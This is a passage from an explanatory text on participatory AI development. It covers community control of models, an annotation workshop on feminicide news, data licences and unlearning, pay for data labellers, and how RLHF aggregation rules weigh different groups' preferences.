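Suresh and colleagues argued in 2024 that a community can have only so much control over a general-purpose model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". Part of the reason is cost. Elmqvist and colleagues note that training such a model can cost more than a billion dollars, and they don't think any community-based process can overcome that barrier.

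The other difficulty is that a general-purpose model isn't designed for one particular use, so participants have little to be specific about. One of the STELA rules was that a chatbot should not pretend to know the user personally. Peter and Devlin doubt that general rules like this suit every use. They compare a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote with a character in a video game. The rule is sensible for the voting chatbot, but a game character who is supposed to be the player's old friend would have to break it.

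Elmqvist and colleagues also summarise an analysis by Young and colleagues (2024) of why participation and commercial AI fit together badly. Companies centralise development, define the public in categories they can count, and value people's input for its effect on the product. People who run participatory projects spread the work out, let groups define themselves, and treat having a say as valuable in itself. A company could fill every census quota and still leave out a group that has organised around a shared problem.

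The usual response is to move participation to where people have more influence. Suresh and colleagues propose a layer for a single domain, between the general model and the applications. People with experience of maternal health, for example, could help shape a layer that several clinics' chatbots share. The participants would know what they were discussing and wouldn't need to repeat the work for every clinic.

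Elmqvist and colleagues likewise think participation has the most influence in fine-tuned and otherwise adapted systems, where local knowledge shapes the training data. A community has more control if it downloads a model with open weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and fine-tunes it itself, because it can then decide when to retrain the model and when to switch it off. If the model is only available on a company's servers, the company can retire it, and the community's version disappears too. Downloading a model avoids this, but the community has to pay for the computers, and the model keeps any behaviour the fine-tuning didn't change.

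Young and colleagues propose shared infrastructure, and argue that participation will need investment comparable to what allowed commercial AI to grow. For small communities, this could mean sharing annotation software, translators, lawyers and standard agreements. Masakhane is decent evidence that some of this works, since its members trained dozens of translation models with the same ready-made program. None of these answers gives a community much control over the underlying general-purpose model. Elmqvist and colleagues raise questions about governing such models but don't claim to resolve them.

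### Inside an annotation workshop

Project-level audits can't show who gets heard during annotation. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe this in unusual detail. From December 2024 to October 2025, they worked with 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries to label news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The labels mark harmful practices, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as explaining the wider pattern of violence. Participants labelled articles rather than comparing model responses, but deciding what counts as a harmful report is much like deciding what makes a response better.

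The organisers drafted the labels in English from existing guidelines and translated them into Spanish and Portuguese. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this read as "crimen pasional" ("crime of passion"), a phrase that has been used to excuse such killings. At the first workshop, participants also disagreed about questions such as whether a report should give the exact location of a crime.

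Gao and colleagues gave up on a single set of labels for everyone instead of settling these disputes by majority vote. They held separate workshops in Spanish and English, with three to five people to a room, grouped by region. They call the aim "tactical consensus", a working agreement that is good enough for one purpose in one context. This worked fairly well for the Spanish speakers, who mostly came from Latin America, but less well in English, where participants came from places as different as Nepal and Kenya. How much say a language group got also depended partly on the organisers' capacity. Portuguese speakers had made up 8% of the first workshop but had no second one, because the organisers were still working out whether they could run it.

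In one Caribbean group, discussion exposed a gap in a label's definition that an annotator working alone would have missed. The group was reading a report from Cuba that said a man had killed a woman with "several machete blows" in a poor settlement. One participant had labelled the phrase as sensationalism. Another argued that reports name weapons like this to mark poor people as a violent "other", and pointed out that nearly all recent feminicides in Puerto Rico involved guns. The first participant then decided that the phrase was also "othering" and that the definition of that label should cover such cases.

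The same exchange shows why group discussion can be risky for preference data. In the final data, someone who changes a label after hearing a good argument looks the same as someone who gives in to a confident speaker. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants shared feminist commitments, which reduced friction. In a workshop that mixed doctors and patients, the patients might well defer to the doctors. A project could record each person's judgment before and after discussion, as CALMA did with participants' rankings, to see who shifts towards whose view.

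The organisers gave up a good deal of control:

- Participants proposed new labels, including one for using the passive voice to excuse the perpetrator.
- They supplied articles from their own regions, and added examples of responsible reporting when they noticed there were too few.
- Some of them led the small groups.
- They discussed whether AI should have any role in reporting on the subject. One hoped the process would teach people enough to make an AI tool unnecessary.
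- Two later proposed their own study of the disagreements in the dataset.

The research team still analysed the transcripts and worked participants' suggestions into new versions of the labels. Participants in later sessions could check and object to those versions, which was a partial safeguard. The organisers also set the pay. They considered asking participants about it but thought this would burden them with a question they could have little influence over.

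The project produced no trained model during the period the study covers, so the organisers never had to decide whether to drop a finished model because participants disliked it. That would be the hardest test of shared control, since dropping a finished model would be much harder for organisers than inviting people to question AI at the start.

Gao and colleagues also question whether more participation is always better. Reading about murders is distressing, and only 28 people chose to keep annotating after the workshops. The researchers recommend letting people choose how deeply to get involved, and change their minds later. A project can do this and still give real power to those who want it, provided it doesn't treat other people's absence as agreement.

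### What health partnerships add

Public health partnerships are a useful comparison because they have written down what makes a partnership fair. By the standard of shared power in community-based participatory research (CBPR), the annotation workshops fall somewhere between Detroit's steering committee, which helped run the research, and the Salinas Valley partners, who mainly advised. Workshop participants had more influence over the categories than advisers usually have, but they didn't hire anyone, and the researchers did the formal analysis.

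CBPR also calls for a long-term commitment. Most of Gao and colleagues' team had worked with a network of activists on feminicide data for five years and had already built tools with them. A developer with a six-week annotation contract couldn't build the same trust by copying the workshop's agenda.

Health research also shows the risk of reusing data without consent. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for work on diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, the tribe's ancestry and other subjects, which members said they had never agreed to. In a 2010 settlement, the university's governing board paid a total of $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood. Some Indigenous nations now run their own research review boards. The Navajo Nation's board approves studies before they begin and reviews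 papers before publication.

### Agreements and approval before release

A written agreement is the simplest way to apply these protections to fine-tuning. It can state who decides each of the six matters in the table, who signs for the community and what happens if the partners disagree. But a small organisation may not be able to afford to enforce it. A partner that keeps the only full copy of the comparisons has more practical leverage, because the developer must ask before training on them again.

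The agreement can also require the community's approval before release. Partners would try the trained model on prompts they had chosen and could refuse its release. If the developer can ignore a refusal, the partners are only being consulted. The partners should settle the grounds for refusal before training begins, because people find it harder to say no once everyone has worked on a model for months.

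Participants often lose control once a system is in use. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on OECD.AI, argues that researchers have become good at involving people in design but have built few institutions that let them exercise authority afterwards. In Malawi, the essay's author is helping to create a voice-based crisis-reporting system. Community councils are to oversee its data practices, model updates and deployment. The work is at an early stage, but travel, translation and payments for the meetings already cost more than a typical AI development budget would allow, and it isn't clear that councils can act quickly enough in an emergency.

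Agreeing in advance on what would stop the system can reduce the number of meetings. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends audit rights and "pause triggers" so that participation doesn't depend on an organiser's goodwill. For example, a clinic and its community partners could agree to suspend a chatbot if more than two of 100 conversations checked each month contained dangerous advice.

Approval also needs renewing, because people change their minds. A researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had asked people to compare ways of allocating resources. At first, many cared about what was near them, but by the end they gave weight to other people's poverty. A model trained on the early comparisons would have preserved views they no longer held.

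### Principles and licences for community data

The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) give communities a broader standard to apply. For preference data, collective benefit would mean that the community gains something from the model, and authority to control would mean that its own institutions decide who may use the comparisons. A developer who ignores CARE breaks no contract unless the partners have written the principles into one.

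Licences are meant to make such principles enforceable. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media created the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori idea of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data, not its owner. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and the benefits should flow back to the people it came from. This suits a community with a trusted institution that can consider requests, but it fits Masakhane's open way of working less well because every new user has to ask.

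African legal researchers designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License to keep data open without giving it away to rich companies. Its name is Igbo for building up a community. Users in Africa and other developing countries get terms much like those of an ordinary open licence, while users elsewhere have to agree on some return for the community. This addresses the complaint on the 1968 poster, although it may be unclear which terms apply to a multinational with an office in Nairobi or Lagos.

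Both licences may protect preference data less well than they protect recordings or stories. Copyright usually covers original expression, and a record that someone preferred answer A to answer B contains hardly any. A written reason or a corrected response is more likely to be covered. If copyright doesn't apply, the licence works mainly as a contract, which may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party. *To be truly participative* notes that the legal status of community-owned data is unclear in most countries.

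Breaches of the licence are also hard to prove. A community can recognise its own recordings in somebody else's dataset, but a model's weights don't contain a list of the comparisons that shaped it. Unless the developer discloses its data or leaves records, the community may never know about a breach.

### Taking data back out of a trained model

Arizona State University could return the Havasupai's blood samples, but deleting a file of comparisons doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. During training, each comparison slightly changes many of the same weights, so no set of weights corresponds to one person's comparisons. In RLHF, the comparisons influence both the reward model and the language model.

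The only reliable way to remove someone's influence from a model is to go back to a version from before it was trained on their data and repeat the training without that data. For a general-purpose model this can be extremely expensive, especially if many later stages of training have followed. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust the finished model to behave as though it had never seen the data. But verifying that the influence is gone is hard, and in some tests a little further training has brought back material that seemed forgotten.

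A developer can also plan ahead by dividing contributors into groups, training a separate model on each group's data and combining the models' answers. When one person withdraws, only one model needs retraining. The saving shrinks quickly, though. With ten groups, ten withdrawals at random would affect

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

groups on average. It would also mean running ten models instead of one.

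A community that fine-tunes its own small model can handle withdrawals much more easily. A few thousand comparisons can often be enough, and the training run takes hours on one rented machine. The project could therefore collect withdrawal requests and retrain every few months without the withdrawn data. It could also store the fine-tuning in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that loads on top of an unchanged base model. Deleting the adapter removes everything the fine-tuning added, unless a developer has merged it into a larger model or trained another model on the adapted model's answers. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall downloaded copies.

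A licence can forbid new uses of the data, but a model already trained on it may keep working as before. An agreement can require the developer to retrain the model and to keep the records that make retraining possible. Requiring partners' approval before release is the strongest protection, because they can still stop the model while there is only one copy.

Even completely removing people's data may not give them what they want. Suppose half the graduates in the Bangalore study withdrew because they objected to a chatbot that recommended antibiotics for colds. Support for the locally usual treatments among those who remained would rise from 54% to 60%, if the study had equal numbers of graduates and people with less schooling. A model retrained on the remaining participants' choices would recommend antibiotics more strongly. Withdrawal protects people who don't want a developer to use their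 judgments, but people who want to change the model need a vote on its release or on the aggregation rule. Organisers should explain this before anyone contributes, and give the date after which they can no longer remove a contribution.

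## Paying and crediting participants

Before people contribute, they also need to know what they will receive. A community project can pay annotators by the hour or by the comparison, and pay advisers a fee for work such as helping to choose prompts. It can also fund a partner organisation's staff, rent and recruitment, or promise a share of any later earnings from the dataset or model. These arrangements compensate different people for different work, so a project that offers only one can leave somebody out. Hamna and colleagues' project, for example, paid its annotators but not the civil-society organisations.

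### Wages for labelling

Wages for training AI vary widely. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). For *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of how safely models handle legal questions, researchers paid 20 interns with legal expertise an average of about $8.99 an hour.

Expertise explains only part of the range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the pay that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, for jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the platforms' median rates ranged from $24 to $300. Some vendors also adjust pay for regional living costs. Scale AI, which supplied annotators for the preference dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025),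 does this, so two people could earn different amounts for the same comparison.

Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. At the median rate, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours of waiting would earn $11.76 an hour. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. A union survey may attract people with grievances, so these figures may be worse than the industry average.

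Pay is far lower in Kenya. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers there in December 2025 through a workers' collective's messaging channel. The most common pay was $200–300 a month, against a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone with that pay and those hours would earn roughly $0.80 to $1.70 an hour. Sixty respondents saw graphic content every day, and those who saw more of it didn't earn more. The researchers didn't pay respondents for taking the survey because institutional policy forbade it.

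Clients can also cut pay abruptly. In November 2025, the recruiting company Mercor ended a project that paid $21 an hour and offered contractors similar work at $16, as Ngo (2025) reports in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. The project was for Meta and had employed about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. At the new rate, a contractor would have had to work 31% more hours to earn the same amount.

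People who need the money have little freedom to refuse a bad task or tell a client that a question makes no sense. Three in four of the Egyptian data workers surveyed in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) depended on platforms to pay their bills. Kenyan labellers have responded by organising through the Data Labelers Association (Koebler, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026). Annotators on a community project that hires through the same platforms would probably work under the same conditions, however carefully the project chose them.

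### Fees for advice

Advisers often work beside salaried professionals. In late 2020, 603 patients, relatives and carers who advise health organisations took the Canadian Patient Partner Survey. Dhamanaskar, Tripp and colleagues analysed the answers about pay in *Patient partner perspectives on compensation* (2024). Of those who answered, 10% said organisations had often or always offered them a salary, and 14% said the same of an honorarium, usually a modest one-off fee. Half often or always felt adequately compensated, and 12% never did.

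One adviser had attended more than 60 working-group meetings unpaid and found out afterwards that all the doctors had received "generous stipends". Others found small payments demeaning, or said they couldn't afford to take time off their paid jobs. One had noticed that organisations that paid advisers treated them more as equals. But 26% of those who answered had refused payment at some point. Some were retired and wanted the health system to keep the money. One thought the comparison with professionals was misleading because volunteers, unlike professionals, can choose not to attend.

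The survey probably understates how many people need pay. It reached only people who were already advising, so it would have missed anyone who stayed away because the work was unpaid. Respondents were 84% white and 77% female, and nearly 90% lived in cities.

*Design and implementation of a Community Expert Group* (Yusuf, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) describes eight people who have experienced homelessness and advise a hospital research centre in Toronto. The centre paid them C$30 an hour from 2020 and raised the rate to C$35 in 2024, after a discussion about the rising cost of living. It also pays for preparation time and public transport, and lends tablets or laptops to those who need them. At C$35 an hour, an adviser who reads for an hour before a two-hour meeting receives C$105 instead of C$70. A preference project that asks partners to review candidate responses at home would also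 need to pay for that time.

Researchers without funding are less likely to pay participants. In *Investigating research study participant compensation practices*, Carson, Fleisher and colleagues (2025) collected 403 applications for ethics approval of low-risk projects, such as interviews and surveys, at the University of California, San Francisco, and analysed the 359 that gave enough detail. After adjusting for participants' time, the odds of payment were 66% lower in unfunded studies than in government-funded ones. The odds were nearly four times as high when researchers planned to recruit economically or educationally disadvantaged people. The study covers research participants, not advisers, and can't show what caused the differences. Still, a grassroots project with no grant would face the same shortage of money, even if its organisers wanted to pay.

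### Late payments and lost benefits

Projects that have money for participants can still struggle to pay them. *Identifying and addressing institutional barriers to community partner compensation for engaged research* (Bilheimer, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, which treated community partners as independent contractors. Partners had to complete a tax form and a checklist to establish that they weren't employees, sometimes for a payment of $50–100, and update the checklist every year. Cheques could arrive two to six months after the invoice. Some partners gave up their payment to avoid the paperwork, and others left because they couldn't wait for the money.

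The university's staff and community partners then wrote a three-page form in plain language for people who earn less than $5,000 a year from the university. Hundreds of people have used it. Several partners and research teams said it was easier and quicker to complete, but that doesn't show how much sooner people get paid.

People on welfare can be worse off accepting a fee than working for nothing. Yusuf and colleagues report that advisers worry about losing housing and health benefits if they declare extra income, which deters some people from taking part or claiming their pay. One person in the Canadian survey would have lost a dollar of disability support for every dollar earned, so they would have gained nothing from a $270 fee or from one twice as large.

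The same person could have accepted gift cards or help with technology. Some benefit programmes count gift cards as income, so organisers should check the local rules before offering them. The Toronto team asks each adviser how they want to be paid, and one chose a lump sum every few months. Bilheimer and colleagues also produced a guide to how payment affects tax and benefits. A project should let people turn down the fee and keep their vote, so that benefit rules don't determine who can represent the community.

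### Money for organisations and a share of later income

Paying individuals doesn't cover the partner organisation's own work. Carter-Edwards, Grewe and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing Cross-Institutional Fiscal and Administrative Barriers and Facilitators*, interviewed 24 researchers, administrators and community partners at four American institutions. One small non-profit had to start work while it waited eight weeks for a cheque. Interviewees also thought the high overhead charges that universities add to grants for general running costs were a source of inequality. They recommended payment in advance, shared decisions about the budget and, in some cases, letting the community organisation manage the grant. However, a few partners had spent advances on items the grant didn't allow and ended up owing money.

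In North Carolina, three community partners founded a company, the PRIME Collective, that can receive money from the university and pass it on to individuals. This spares people much of the university's paperwork but doesn't remove the risk to their benefits. It also gives the company some power over who earns money from research. A partnership could limit that power by publishing pay rates and the reasons for choosing each person.

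Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse, has tried several of these arrangements. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, studied its work from the inside for eight months. Tattle paid four feminist media organisations for a list of slurs. It also paid 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, for a set of Hindi prompts that test whether models are safe. They received 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, about ten times the usual Indian rate for data work. One earlier contributor still declined to join because they expected more. The funder had accepted the project only as a pilot, and Tattle thought it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets at such rates.

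Tattle also considered charging social media companies for the slur list and sharing the income with contributors, but it hasn't decided. Most of the contributors Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed left such decisions to Tattle. Many would rather give the companies the data for free if that gave women and queer people some protection.

A royalty is a risky substitute for a fee. If a clinic's chatbot earned $20,000 a year in licence fees and the developer set aside 5% for its 24 contributors, each would receive about $42 a year. They would receive nothing if the chatbot failed. A royalty makes more sense on top of a fee, because contributors then benefit if the product does unexpectedly well. Either way, the developer would have to track the income and keep in touch with everyone for years.

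Crediting participants costs less than paying them. Several of the Toronto advisers co-authored the account of their group, and two patient partners co-authored the Canadian analysis. Masakhane credited its whole community as first author, while Aya gave its volunteers points and gifts. Authorship can help someone find work or a place at university, but it doesn't pay for travel to meetings. It can also expose people who have spoken about abuse or illness, so contributors should be able to use a pseudonym or leave their name off.

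### Whether pay changes the judgments

Higher pay doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In experiments published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk different amounts to put images in order and solve word puzzles. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but didn't do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care. Both tasks had right answers, so the result may not apply when people are asked for their preferences.

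Pay can improve a dataset by changing who contributes. Carson and colleagues cite research that links higher payment to samples whose racial and ethnic make-up is closer to the population's. If a project in Bangalore relied on people who could give up a day's income, it might lose many of those with less schooling, who preferred the usual local treatments most often. Paying them could keep them in the sample and so change the study's result.

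Payment terms can do harm, especially when they reward speed. More than half of the American data workers whose clients set an expected time for each task said that time was often too short to do the task accurately. A rushed worker has a reason to pick the longer or more confident answer without checking it.

Paying a bonus for careful work requires a way to recognise it, which is difficult when there is no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways. A company can have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator agrees, or show the annotator some pairs twice and count how often they repeat their choice.

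The Bangalore figures illustrate the problem with basing a bonus on agreement with an expert. Suppose 54% of careful annotators prefer the antibiotics chatbot, and the expert always prefers the one that follows the guidelines. Careful annotators would then agree with the expert 46% of the time. People who chose at random would agree 50% of the time, so they would be slightly more likely to earn the bonus.

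Repeated questions avoid this because they compare people only with themselves. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance that an annotator repeats a choice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of questions the annotator considers carefully, and δ measures how inconsistent they are even when they try. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time. Somebody who guesses on a fifth of the questions does so 86% of the time, and somebody who always guesses does so half the time.

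Those differences are hard to detect with few questions. Suppose a project repeats ten pairs and pays a bonus for at least nine matches. The fully careful annotator would earn it 91% of the time, and the one who guesses on a fifth of the questions would earn it 58% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of checks grows, a bonus that rises steadily with the score approaches the ideal contract faster than an all-or-nothing bonus. They compared the checks using real preference data, but they analyzed the contracts mathematically and did not pay annotators under them.

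If pay depends on answering repeated questions consistently, someone could get a perfect score without thinking by always picking the longer answer, while someone who changed their mind after a good discussion would lose money. A community project could therefore repeat questions only within the same stage, before or after discussion, and use the results to find confusing questions or tired annotators. A flat fee for the session would remove the reason to game the check.

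### The case for working unpaid

Some people refuse payment because they want to stay independent. An adviser in the Canadian survey feared that being paid would mean focusing on the organisation's priorities instead of being the "unfiltered voice" of the community. Another, who was paid by the hour, claimed fewer hours than they had worked because they feared a large bill would end the invitations. A community partner who depends on a developer's fees might likewise hesitate to block the release of a model.

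There is also a good case for volunteering when people own the project. Speakers who build a dictionary or translation tool for themselves aren't working for a company for free, and a wage might bring in people who care less about the language. The case weakens if a company later profits from the result, or if only people with spare time can join. Dhamanaskar and colleagues found that even people who wanted no money for themselves often supported paying others.

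A developer can pay participants and still protect their independence by giving a community organisation the whole budget in advance, with fixed rates that don't depend on which answers people choose or whether they approve the model. Anyone who preferred to volunteer could still do so. The developer would keep some influence because it chooses whom to fund next time, but a longer agreement or a second funder would reduce that influence.

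### An illustrative budget

All the figures in this example are assumptions. Twenty-four community members meet for a total of nine hours at $30 an hour, and each makes 60 comparisons. The alternative is to buy the same number of comparisons from crowd workers:

| | Community workshop | Crowd work |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $30 | $15 |
| Comparisons per person per hour | 6.7 | 40 |
| Time per comparison | 9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
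| Pay for 1,440 comparisons | $6,480 | $540 |
| Pay per comparison | $4.50 | about $0.38 |

Each comparison costs 12 times as much in the workshop as it does with the crowd. The higher wage doubles the cost, and the slower pace multiplies it by six. If the community members worked as fast as the crowd, each comparison would cost $0.75 at $30 an hour.

The extra time allows participants to discuss the task. They can question the prompts, reject a pair that offers no real choice, write a missing answer and explain why a treatment is impractical. A developer could buy 17,280 crowd comparisons for $6,480, but they wouldn't include any of this feedback if the crowd workers didn't know the place.

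Paying 24 people doesn't make them representative or their 1,440 comparisons independent. If each person's answers are as alike as in the earlier Aya example (ρ = 0.3), the comparisons provide about as much information as one comparison from each of 77 people. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. The fee also doesn't give participants any control over how the developer uses their answers.

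The budget also covers only participants' pay. Adding an assumed $4,000 for the partner organisation and $2,000 for travel, childcare and a facilitator would raise the cost to $8.67 per comparison. The crowd figure leaves out platform fees and quality checks. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from one dollar to more than ten, which is closer to what a commercial buyer pays. The workshop's cost falls within that range.

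A developer could use the workshop to decide on the prompts and candidate responses, then pay a wider sample of the same community to compare the responses. Paying another 300 people $30 each for an hour's work would cost $9,000. They would make 12,000 comparisons at the crowd's pace, or 6,000 at half that pace, which would give them three minutes for each.

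## Turning a community's judgments into training

A developer who adds a workshop's comparisons to a larger set from crowd workers has to decide how much each comparison counts. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, to a health question. Of the 900 from the general public, 80% prefer A, compared with only 20% of the 100 from a local community. These hypothetical groups are further apart than the graduates and the less-schooled were in Bangalore, but the arithmetic works the same way for smaller gaps.

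### What each way of counting assumes

If the developer pools everyone's judgments, the share for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that share into a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Other weights give other gaps:

| Rule | Share for A | Reward gap | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 1,000 annotators | 74% | 1.05 | A, for everyone |
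| Give the two groups equal weight | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| Use the community alone | 20% | −1.39 | B, for everyone |

Later training can magnify these gaps. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal case, in which training multiplies the model's starting odds of writing A instead of B by exp(β × gap), where β measures how hard the training pushes. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the pooled gap makes it write A 74% of the time at β = 1 and 99.5% of the time at β = 5. A gap of zero leaves the starting odds unchanged, so a model that wrote A nine times out of ten would still do so. Equal weighting therefore doesn't guarantee the community an equal share of the answers.

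Pooling gives every annotator equal weight, which makes most sense when the annotators are representative of the people who will use the model. In the example, the community may supply a tenth of the annotators only because the developer couldn't afford to recruit more. Adding another 100 community members would lower A's share to 69%, but A would stay ahead until the community had supplied as many annotators as the public.

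Equal weighting gives each community member nine times the influence of anyone else. That may be fair if the two groups have agreed to share the decision equally, but the result depends on who draws the groups. Dividing the public into three groups of 300 would cut the community's weight to a quarter and put A back in front with 65%. Training only on the community's judgments treats the decision as the community's own. This suits a model that only members use and that affects only them, but advice about antibiotics also affects people outside the community.

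None of these rules takes account of how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A model trained on all the customers' pooled choices mentions the grant less often, because each comparison records which answer someone preferred but not what was at stake for them. Most users gain slightly, while some low-income students never learn how they could afford to go.

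### Raising the worst-served group

An egalitarian developer could train the model to improve results for whichever group it serves worst. In the example, the model would write A and B equally often, so both groups would get the response they prefer 50% of the time. Compared with always writing A, the community gains 30 percentage points and the public loses 30. Because the public is nine times larger, the average falls from 74% to 50%.

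The trade-off is much smaller when one response can please both groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) simulated a majority that wanted cheerful film reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. Training on pooled preferences produced cheerful but long reviews, while training for the worst-served group produced reviews that were both cheerful and short.

They repeated the test with a larger model and three pairs of simulated user groups. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the model produced by pooled training beat the original model on the minority's preferences only 45–46% of the time, so the minority would have been slightly better off without the training. The egalitarian method raised this to 56–60% without making the majority worse off. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results on only 50 prompts, so small differences are unreliable,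 but the minority gained at least ten points in all three cases.

The method doesn't require knowing anyone's group in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. This could reveal a division that nobody thought to ask about. It could also produce groups that no community would recognise and nobody speaks for.

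Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also grouped 60 simulated raters by their choices. Separate reward models predicted preferences correctly 68% of the time, compared with 47% for a pooled model, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. But the simulation had three equal groups of 20 raters, so the result reflects conflicting tastes more than the disadvantage of being a small group. The pooled model was also a weak baseline because it did worse than chance.

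*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tests a compromise in which the weights adapt during training. It reports that adaptive weights served the worst-off group better than a plain average did, while following the highest group score could leave some groups far behind. Its fairness index is higher when groups' scores are similar, even if they are all low, so a project should also look at the lowest group's score.

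### When there are more than two responses

With two responses and fixed weights, the one with more support wins, but with three or more, the winner can depend on the voting rule. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how to combine people's preferences, have compared such rules for centuries. RLHF effectively uses one of them, the Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time somebody ranks it above another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, assuming plenty of data, evenly chosen pairs and a separate score for each response.

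*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Small changes to the same example give different winners:

| Change | Red | Blue | Green | Second blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
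| None | **7** | 6 | 2 | – |
| Remove green | 2 | **3** | – | – |
| Add a second blue that everyone ranks just below the first | 9 | **11** | 4 | 6 |
| Blue's three supporters falsely rank red last | 4 | **6** | 5 | – |

In the second row, removing green makes blue win, although nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. Whoever chooses the candidate responses can therefore affect which one wins, even by adding or removing a response that nobody likes best.

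The third row matters because language models produce many near-copies. If a developer samples four responses and three are versions of the same secular answer, the duplicates can change the scores of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide what counts as close. Two answers about a leukaemia diagnosis might differ by only a few words, such as whether the doctor speaks to the patient or the family, and a community might consider those words the most important part.

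The last row shows why annotators might want to misreport their preferences. An individual rarely knows enough about everyone else's choices to do this well, but an organised group may. A fair process requires the community partner to explain the aggregation rule to members, but this also makes the rule easier to exploit.

Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they train. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with Copeland, a rule that counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. Blue wins both of its contests by three votes to two, so it would beat red. Neither result is obviously wrong. Two people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. Borda tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable, and critics complain that these can be bland. Under Borda, a response that greatly pleases one community might lose to a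 forgettable one because it annoys everyone else.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem explains why a better rule won't remove all of these problems. With at least three options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options without regard to the others. Borda fails the last condition, as removing green shows. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no way of pooling preferences is neutral. It concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores to probabilities.

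Real reward models can even fail the unanimity condition. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley-Terry training and many similar methods can violate basic standards of social choice. The same parameters score every response, so adjusting them to fit common comparisons can reverse a rare one, even one on which every annotator agreed. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes fewer such errors, though only for a simple kind of reward model. Community partners can check for this failure by listing the pairs on which all their members agreed and seeing whether the preferred response scores higher.

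Another approach is to choose at random instead of naming a single winner. When majorities go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a maximal lottery picks among the three with odds chosen so that no other mixture would beat it on average. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this kind of mixture. It wouldn't help the community in the opening example, where the maximal lottery would always pick A because A beats B by 74% to 26%.

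### Giving groups different answers

The conflict in the example largely disappears if the model can give A to the public and B to the community. Both groups then get the response they prefer 80% of the time, which no single answer can achieve. This requires the model to identify which group the user belongs to, or the user to state it.

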